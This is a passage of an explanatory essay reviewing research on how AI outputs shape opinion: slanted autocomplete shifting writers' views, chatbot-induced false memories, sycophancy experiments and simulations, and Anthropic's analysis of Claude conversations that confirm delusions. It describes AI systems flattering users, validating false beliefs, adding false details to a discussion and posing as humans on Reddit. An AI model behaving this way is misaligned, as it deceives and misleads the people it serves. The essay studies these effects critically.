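They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the one telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect. The posts were from 2016 and covered one subject, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

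### The missing neutral baseline

Measuring slant requires a neutral text for comparison. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's editors also select, compress and reword. The difference of 0.10 therefore shows only how far apart the two accounts are. GPT-4o's could lean left, Wikipedia's could lean right, or both could lean the same way by different amounts. Comparing the liberal and conservative summaries with each other avoids this problem because the same model wrote both about the same events. That comparison can show how much a deliberate slant matters, but not whether the default answer is slanted.

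A peer reviewer raised a similar objection to the San Diego study, which had no summaries written by people. People also drop details and change the tone when they summarise, so a rate of 26% might be worse than theirs, about the same or better. Alessa and colleagues conceded this but argued that the models should be judged on whether their errors are acceptable, because people could never summarise text on the same scale. They also argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The paper's editor disagreed, because summarising an interview would be pointless if that were true.

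An AI summary should be compared with what the reader would otherwise have read, which might be the reviews themselves for a shopper or a journalist's summary for someone interested in an interview. The study cannot show whether the journalist's summary or the AI's is more faithful.

Slant is even harder to judge in recommendations, because there may be no original to compare them with. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what sort of company to start. The prompts did not mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, including 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investments, and usually came first. AI may be a good field to enter, and no one knows how often it should appear in such a list. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call this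 result "prominence" and reserve "bias" for cases where they have records to check against.

The models' salary estimates can be checked against US government records. On average, the models overestimated pay in AI jobs by 11.0% and pay in closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the estimates rose by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. This is good evidence that the output is slanted. The effect on people is unknown, because the researchers did not test whether seeing these lists or salary estimates makes people more likely to choose an AI degree, job or investment.

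## Writing with AI suggestions

A slanted writing suggestion can affect what people say, as well as what they read. Many email programs and word processors use a language model to suggest the next few words whenever the writer pauses. The writer can accept them by pressing a key, edit them or keep typing. Someone who types "Social media has" and sees "helped families stay in touch" has to decide whether they agree before going back to the sentence they had in mind.

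As expected, a text becomes more slanted when its writer accepts slanted suggestions. Researchers have also tested whether the writer's own opinion changes.

### The social media experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test. The researchers asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence of the replies.

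The favourable suggestions made participants 2.04 times as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical ones made them 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to the 57% that multiplying 28% by 2.04 would give.

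Convenience explains some of the slant, which was strongest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. One participant in ten took more than 75% of their post from the model. But on average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences with no help, and the suggestions still affected people who spent four to six minutes writing (d = 0.34, compared with 0.5 across all participants).

Writers' opinions shifted less than their posts did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had seen favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers (d = 0.22). Critical suggestions shifted opinions in the other direction (d = 0.19).

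Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. These recollections differed by 0.14 of a standard deviation depending on which suggestions people had seen. The suggestions may have changed how people remembered their earlier opinions, or the groups may have differed slightly from the start. An initial difference of that size would account for much of an effect of about 0.2.

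Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the suggestions called them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most participants in both groups did not think the assistant had changed their argument.

### Testing, the death penalty and other issues

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

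In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and were about 24 words long. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. Everyone then rated their opinion on testing and answered questions on unrelated subjects, which were included to disguise the study's purpose.

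People with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the model's position than unaided writers. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

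The opinions of writers given AI suggestions moved towards those suggestions, while unaided writers' opinions did not change. The researchers already had the earlier ratings, so this result doesn't depend on memory, unlike the measure of earlier opinions in the social media experiment.

If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, a shift of nearly half a point is an effect size (d) of almost 0.4, roughly twice that in the social media experiment. The effect may be larger because the newer models wrote more convincing suggestions, but the topics and questions also differed.

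According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". So at most about a quarter recognised the bias, and probably fewer, since some of the rest may have given a neutral answer.

### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it immediately afterward. They expected this knowledge to help people resist the suggestions, but neither measure reduced the shift, as senior author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

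Dolan describes the warning as an explicit statement that the tool was biased, whereas Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A general notice would be of little use, because people can't learn from it which way the suggestions lean. Even with a precise warning, they aren't told how far their own opinion has moved. People who learn afterwards that the suggestions were biased may still find the arguments convincing.

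The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. If the researchers divided participants evenly among unaided writers, people with no warning and the two warned groups, each group had about 274 people. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.24, or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis used the earlier ratings. It would probably not detect a warning that reduced an effect from 0.4 to 0.3. The result is good evidence that these warnings did not remove most of the influence, but weaker evidence that they did nothing.

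### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. The comparison with the list and the results for people who accepted no suggestions still help narrow it down.

The simplest explanation is that people read one-sided arguments and found some of them convincing. That would explain why opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, since they could still read them. The weaker effect of the list suggests that reading the arguments is not the whole explanation, but only if both groups paid similar attention to them. People could skim the list in a few seconds and then forget it, while suggestions kept appearing as they wrote.

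*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the social media experiment. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of the average 250-second session. In the testing experiment, autocomplete may have had more effect than the list because people using it spent longer reading the arguments and had read them more recently. A fairer comparison would show both groups suggestions at the same moments but disable the accept key for one group.

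Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments alone explain their result, because the posts were slanted from the first sentence instead of becoming more slanted as they went on. But a suggestion can change the first sentence without convincing the writer. The researchers also point out that most participants didn't notice the slant, but people can learn an argument without noticing that opposing arguments are missing.

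The suggestions may also set off biased scanning, a one-sided search of memory much like the selective recall proposed for anchoring. After seeing a suggestion about phone addiction, a writer might remember evenings wasted on scrolling and forget a friend they made online. This could happen even if the writer accepts no suggestions. Biased scanning could also explain why autocomplete had more effect than the list, because autocomplete suggestions appear during pauses, when writers are looking for something to say.

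Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Several reported that the suggestions interrupted their thoughts, and one said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. But some people who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a counterargument, which would lead them to search their memory for reasons against the suggestion rather than for it.

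The writing sessions support these accounts. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with its help. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic also had 1.65 times the odds of typing something about it themselves, not counting suggested text they accepted.

That last figure probably overstates the influence, because autocomplete continues what the writer has started. Someone who was going to write about addiction anyway would get more suggestions about it. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and also show that people wrote more about the topics their assistant favoured. However, the reanalysis only covers what people wrote about, not whether remembering more reasons on one side changed their opinions.

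Another possibility is self-perception, in which people infer what they think from what they have done. Someone who has just written five sentences in favour of standardised tests may conclude that they support them. This would explain why autocomplete shifted opinions more than the list did, if it also made the essays more slanted. The simplest version, in which people infer their opinions from the model's words in their essays, does not easily explain shifts among people who accepted no suggestions. But those people could still have written slanted essays in their own words. Researchers could check whether opinions shifted even among people whose essays did not lean towards the model's side.

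Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may differ from the average unaided writer. In the social media experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. If the same happened in the testing experiment, those who accepted none probably began with less favourable views of testing. That would make a shift towards testing harder to detect, so this self-selection is unlikely to have caused the shift.

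The last explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. A writer whose text conflicts with their opinion may change the opinion to reduce the discomfort. The best evidence comes from an experiment without AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. The researchers asked some students to argue for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, and others to suggest further policies for the university to consider.

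Students who argued for the unpopular policy became more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). The effect is close to that in the social media experiment and shows that writing can change opinions even when nobody supplies the arguments.

Whether dissonance was the cause is less clear. The usual version of the theory predicts a larger effect when people feel free to refuse, because they cannot blame the instructions for what they wrote. Reminding students that the task was voluntary made them feel freer but did not change the effect on their opinions (d = −0.03). Students who argued for the unpopular policy felt more conflicted than the others, but those who felt most conflicted were less favourable to it afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues accept that students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons, but think dissonance could still have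 contributed.

Dissonance explains autocomplete's influence even less well. In Bhat and colleagues' interviews, people mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with, or at least did not object to, so they should have felt little conflict. People who accepted no suggestions had even less to reconcile, unless they had written slanted sentences of their own. The list readers' results do not help much in testing this explanation, because those readers also wrote essays and could have felt the same conflict.

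The shift in people's opinions seems most likely to come from a one-sided search of memory (biased scanning) together with exposure to the arguments, but the evidence for this is mainly interviews and correlations. Researchers could test it by interrupting people as they write and asking them to list reasons for the opposite view. If biased scanning is responsible, the shift should be smaller even though people have seen the same suggestions.

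### Ordinary autocomplete

The suggestions in these experiments were deliberately slanted. When Jakesch and colleagues put a hidden instruction only at the start of the text, GPT-3's suggestions tended to follow the writer's view if the writer argued strongly for the other side. To keep the slant, the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the latest sentence. Ordinary autocomplete may therefore reinforce a firm opinion more often than it opposes one.

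Tsirtsis and colleagues found that ordinary models can still introduce a slant when drafting and editing posts. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers gave their views on a political proposition. An AI model turned each writer's views into a paragraph, which the writer then edited until it reflected their opinion. Readers didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, but they still formed different impressions of the writers and their opinions when AI was used. The study didn't measure whether the writers changed their minds.

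People don't always adopt a bias when they write with AI. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which students who used a German-language assistant for peer review showed no gender bias in their writing, but the assistant's suggestions had no significant gender bias for them to adopt. The paper also cites work by Baumler and Daumé III, in which stereotypes persisted in people's stories even when the model suggested words that contradicted those stereotypes. The suggestions were single words, which may be too short to change the direction of a story.

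The effect may also be smaller for firmly held opinions. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it. The second *Science Advances* experiment included the death penalty, on which many Americans do have firm views, but it had only about 274 people per topic if the split was even. With four groups, that leaves about 69 in each, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on a single topic would extend roughly 0.33 either side of the estimate. The effect on the death penalty could therefore be much weaker than the average across topics.

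None of these experiments measured people's opinions again weeks later, so the shifts could have faded quickly. Naaman told Science News that changing the result of an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That number may be right for a close race, but the experiments measured opinions on policies just after people had written about them, not votes. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote both autocomplete papers and the reanalysis, so a replication by an independent team would be especially valuable. It could use an unmodified commercial assistant, record people's opinions beforehand and ask for them again a month after the last writing session.

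## Repetition, agreement and feedback in repeated use

Most of the experiments so far exposed people to AI-generated content once. Regular users come back to a chatbot with the same worries and opinions, so they may read the same claim many times. Each answer also depends partly on what they have already said.

### Repeated statements

In 1977 Hasher and colleagues asked college students to rate the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up repeatedly and others only once. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that students rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether or not they were. This is now called the illusory truth effect. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) adds that ratings of the other statements fell slightly.

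The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Repetition can be a good reason to believe something if it comes from several independent sources, but not if one source is repeating itself.

*CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of d = 0.50, and a 2015 study in which repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people already knew. The 2018 review, however, quotes another source's claim that the effect disappears when people know the truth. Both could be right if people often fail to check a familiar-sounding claim against their own knowledge.

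*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the illusory truth effect gets stronger with more repetitions and weaker with a longer gap before the rating. It also reports that people who rate a statement's truth when they first see it don't rate it higher later. This is hard to reconcile with the 1977 experiment, in which students rated the statements at every session and still rated the repeated ones higher over time.

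Most research connecting this effect with AI, including *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* and *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, has used language models in place of people. If repetition works by making a claim easier to process, it should make a false claim more believable whoever wrote it. A chatbot could still expose people to more repetitions, for example by restating the claim each time they return to the subject.

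### False memories

Chatbots can also change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan and colleagues questioned people about a crime they had watched on video. Some questions were misleading, as a question about the colour of a getaway car would be if the robbers had left on foot.

When a chatbot built on a language model asked misleading questions, 36.4% of responses to those questions were false memories, compared with 26.8% for a scripted chatbot and 21.6% for a survey. A week later, the rate for the language model was about the same, at 36.8%.

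The language model could tell people that a wrong answer was correct. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such confirmation increased false memories, as did repeating the suggestion. A human interviewer who gave the same feedback might have caused as many false memories, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

In a 2025 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a chatbot slipped false details into a discussion of an article that people had just read. This produced more false memories than a misleading written summary did.

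### Chatbots that take the user's side

A sycophantic chatbot confirms opinions in much the same way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The paper describes the 48% as a difference from the human rate, so it probably means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

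The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, picking only posts on which readers had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The figure for the forum's readers was 0% because of how the posts were picked.

These rates may not describe current chatbots, because the 11 models included older ones such as GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not gone away.

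Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

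| Experiment | Extra belief in being right after the agreeing reply, in points | Change in willingness to make amends, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The confidence intervals for the live conversation imply effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.6 for belief in being right and 0.26 for willingness to make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

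The agreeing chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This may partly explain the effect, though the researchers didn't vary it separately.

All these figures compare agreement with criticism, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. The differences may come from the agreeing chatbot making people more stubborn, the critical one making them more apologetic, or both.

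There is also no way to tell who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint of the same research that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and for them the critical chatbot would have been the misleading one. The imagined disputes could at least be judged against the verdict of Reddit readers.

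Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Some described the adviser as "objective" or "fair". People told a reply came from AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it had much the same effect on their judgements.

Rathje and colleagues found similar effects in their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and participants rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. They also preferred the sycophantic replies and wanted to use the chatbot again.

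If people return to the chatbot that agrees with them, they'll get more agreement over time than a single conversation would reveal. Training on users' ratings can add to this by rewarding agreement. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured effects after a single reply or conversation, so they can't show whether further agreeable conversations add to the effect of the first.

### What agreement is worth

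Sometimes agreement should make people more confident. Suppose someone is 60% sure that their landlord is overcharging them, and a chatbot agrees three times. They treat the replies as independent evidence, each twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. The starting odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and Bayes' rule doubles them with each reply:

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 12 ÷ 13, or about 92%. But if the chatbot would have agreed regardless of the truth, each reply is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 and the correct probability is still 60%.

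Real chatbots probably fall in between. Suppose an honest reply agrees 80% of the time when the belief is true and 40% when it is false, which gives the same ratio of 2. If the chatbot agrees regardless of the truth in 60% of its replies and is honest in the rest, the chance of agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 when the belief is true and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 when it is false. Each agreeing reply then multiplies the odds by only 0.92 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.21.

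| How the chatbot produces its three agreeing replies | Belief they justify, starting from 60% |
|---|---|
| Three independent, honest judgements | 92% |
| One honest judgement, repeated twice | 75% |
| Agrees automatically 60% of the time, otherwise judges honestly and independently | 73% |
| Always agrees | 60% |

The second row matters even for a chatbot that never flatters anyone. Three answers from one language model draw on the same training data, so they are closer to one opinion repeated three times than to three independent opinions.

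Disagreement from a sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, is as strong a piece of evidence as disagreement from a fully honest one. In the third row's example, the chatbot disagrees 8% of the time when the belief is true and 24% of the time when it is false. The ratio is one to three for both chatbots, so a single disagreement should lower the person's confidence in the belief from 60% to 33%.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

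Batista and Griffiths show that the examples chatbots supply can mislead people in the same way. Suppose someone who doesn't know whether films are getting longer or shorter guesses "longer" and asks for an example. They would expect the example to be a long film two-thirds of the time if films are getting longer and one-third of the time if they are getting shorter. The chatbot picks its example as if the guess were correct, but the user thinks it picked one at random.

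Two-thirds of the people who guess "longer" will then see a long film and raise their belief to 67%, while the rest will see a short one and lower it to 33%. Their average belief that films are getting longer rises to

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 ≈ 56%

Among people who guessed "shorter", it falls to 44%. If equal numbers made each guess, the average across everyone is still 50%, so the group has learned nothing. But each person tends to become surer of their own guess, and further examples make this worse. This happens even without bias, as long as people assume that the examples are a fair sample.

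To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many other rules fit, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it, then saw a new set from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Every set obeyed the true rule, but the instructions for choosing the sets varied.

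| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction on examples, told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary behaviour, no special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people using the deliberately sycophantic versions. People using the praising version found the rule no less often than those using the ordinary one, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery.

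More people dropped out of the random condition than out of the others, but too few to explain the gap. About 16% of participants in the random condition gave no final confidence rating. Even if a similar share had left without finding the rule, the success rate would still have been about 25%.

Contradicting people's guesses did not help significantly more than confirming them. One contradiction may not be enough for people to find the correct rule. Someone who sees 2, 8, 14 has to give up "increases by 2", but can replace it with "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong.

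### False certainty in a simulated conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modelled much longer conversations. A simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. In each round, the chatbot has two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.

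An impartial chatbot picks a piece of information at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the user's latest opinion, even if it has to make something up. The user doesn't know about the sycophancy and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule as if every reply were impartial.

Each reply therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% certain of the falsehood, the user needs 12 more replies for it than against it, since 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Simulated users almost never became that certain with the impartial chatbot, but half of them did when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was already higher than with the impartial chatbot when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

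Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that flattered users only with true facts. This reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so a chatbot that picks at random presents a supporting fact 40% of the time. If it can choose between two facts, the chance that at least one supports the falsehood rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A user who keeps stating the false belief will therefore hear more true facts for it than against it.

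These "ideal" users update their beliefs correctly but start with a false assumption about the chatbot. In another version of the model, users knew exactly how the sycophancy worked but not how often it occurred. They did much better, though their rate of false certainty was still above the baseline when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. Probability theory keeps that rate low. Someone who starts at 50% and reasons correctly from correct assumptions will become 99% certain of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible.

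The simulated users could consult only the chatbot. A real person might also mention the belief to a friend or a doctor and get evidence that does not depend on what they just told the chatbot. The model better describes people who have stopped discussing their beliefs with others.

### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

A sycophantic AI system repeats a person's own opinion back to them. An AI system can also learn a bias from one group of people and pass it on to another. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this effect with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, and showed a slight bias towards sad. An AI system trained on their answers showed a stronger bias, and new participants who worked with it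 became more biased.

AI can exaggerate a bias by choosing the most likely answer. If people call an ambiguous face sad 53% of the time, a system that always gives the most common answer will call it sad every time.

Glickman and Sharot found that biases grew significantly more when people interacted with AI than when they interacted with each other. They attribute this partly to the AI's exaggeration and partly to how people see AI. The Debrief, a news site, reports that participants were less influenced when the researchers told them the AI's judgements came from a person.

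Cheng and colleagues found no such difference for advice about disputes. This may be because people think AI is better than humans at judging pictures but not disputes, although the two sets of experiments also differed in many other ways.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect in which small errors become much larger. Suppose people lean 3 points towards "sad", and an AI that learns from them multiplies any lean by four, so it leans 12 points. If its users move 30% of the way towards the AI's lean, theirs becomes 3 + 0.3 × (12 − 3) = 5.7 points. A new AI system that learns from those users would lean 4 × 5.7 = 22.8 points, and a fresh group that starts at 3 would end up at 3 + 0.3 × (22.8 − 3) ≈ 8.9.

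The second step happens only if the new system is trained on data from people whom the first one influenced. Data from other people, or correct answers from another source, would dilute the bias. The process can also help people. Glickman told The Debrief that accurate AI improved participants' judgements.

### Patterns in real conversations

Evidence from ordinary use comes mainly from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user worse off by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

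One of Anthropic's models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, validating a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion was severe. For values, severe meant that the user systematically left moral judgements to the chatbot. For actions, it meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

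| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential for it | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that strangers are following the user |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts it |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user sends messages that Claude scripted word for word |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software.

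Distorted beliefs most often came from sycophantic agreement, and outright invention was rare. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most of these groups of conversations the distortion grew over time. This resembles the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. When users wanted moral verdicts or scripts, the pattern was usually stable, with the same kind of request and answer repeated.

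The rates for severe cases are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors matter. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs. In the other direction, the filter missed around a tenth of the relevant conversations.

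A rate per conversation also doesn't give the share of people affected. If cases of severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred at random, someone who had five conversations a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one within a year. If they were concentrated among a few heavy users, almost everyone else would have none. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

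Above all, the ratings describe the potential for harm. To show that a conversation distorted someone's beliefs, the researchers would need to know what the person believed beforehand, what they would have believed without Claude, and whether the change lasted. Transcripts rarely contain any of this. Someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have forgotten the idea by the next day or may have believed it for years, and users who regret sending a message may never come back to say so.

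The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a distorted belief, and signs in 0.018% that users had acted against their own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. This is consistent with the experiments, in which people preferred agreement, although people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

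Potentially distorting conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot determine why. Possible explanations include changes in Claude, in its users, in what they were willing to discuss and in which conversations they chose to rate.

### Reports of delusions

Journalists and doctors have described people who developed delusions during long periods of chatbot use. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 such cases, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. In one case, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

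Dohnány et al. propose that the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other, making a vulnerable person more convinced and more isolated. The simulation and the Claude transcripts are consistent with this, but neither shows that chatbots cause psychiatric illness.

Someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. There may also be other causes. The accountant, for example, was taking ketamine, which can distort perception, and reportedly took more on the chatbot's advice. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some of them would develop delusions each year anyway. A chatbot could also worsen an episode that began for another reason, and a list of cases isn't enough to tell whether it did so or caused the episode.

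Researchers could use medical records and chat logs to establish whether the first symptoms came before or after the heavy use. They would also need a comparison group of equally heavy users who did not become ill, to see whether their chatbots had agreed with them less.

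## What separates incidental influence from manipulation

A chatbot that sides with its users in every quarrel can make them less willing to apologise, even if nobody who built it wanted that. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The provisional definition combined hidden purposes, deception and the exploitation of weaknesses in judgement. Philosophers usually defend these as separate accounts of manipulation, and the chatbot counts as manipulative under some of them but not others.

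Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable choice. Robert Noggle surveys the competing theories of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026).

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability, which may be a common bias such as anchoring or a personal circumstance such as debt. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it if they tried.

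The main argument for this view is that people can allow for influences they know about. A shopper can discount a salesman's praise if she knows he earns commission, but not if he poses as another customer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, defining manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines a clear example, AI accounts that argued with Reddit users while posing as people, sometimes with invented professions or life experiences.

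Open guilt-tripping is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see exactly what Mike is doing and why, yet it seems natural to say that he manipulated her.

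Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping. Mike's case doesn't fit this, because he hides nothing and still gets what he wants.

Klenk also objects that, on this account, an influence no longer counts as manipulation once the target notices it. If a car buyer notices that the salesman is playing on their pride, the salesman has not manipulated them, so whether manipulation occurred depends on how alert the buyer was. This objection is weaker than the one about the guilt trip, because Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman still attempted to manipulate the buyer, just as a burglar who finds an empty safe has still attempted theft.

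Noticing an influence may also weaken it less than the account assumes. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, recognising the chatbot's political bias did not clearly protect people from its influence.

### Bypassing reason

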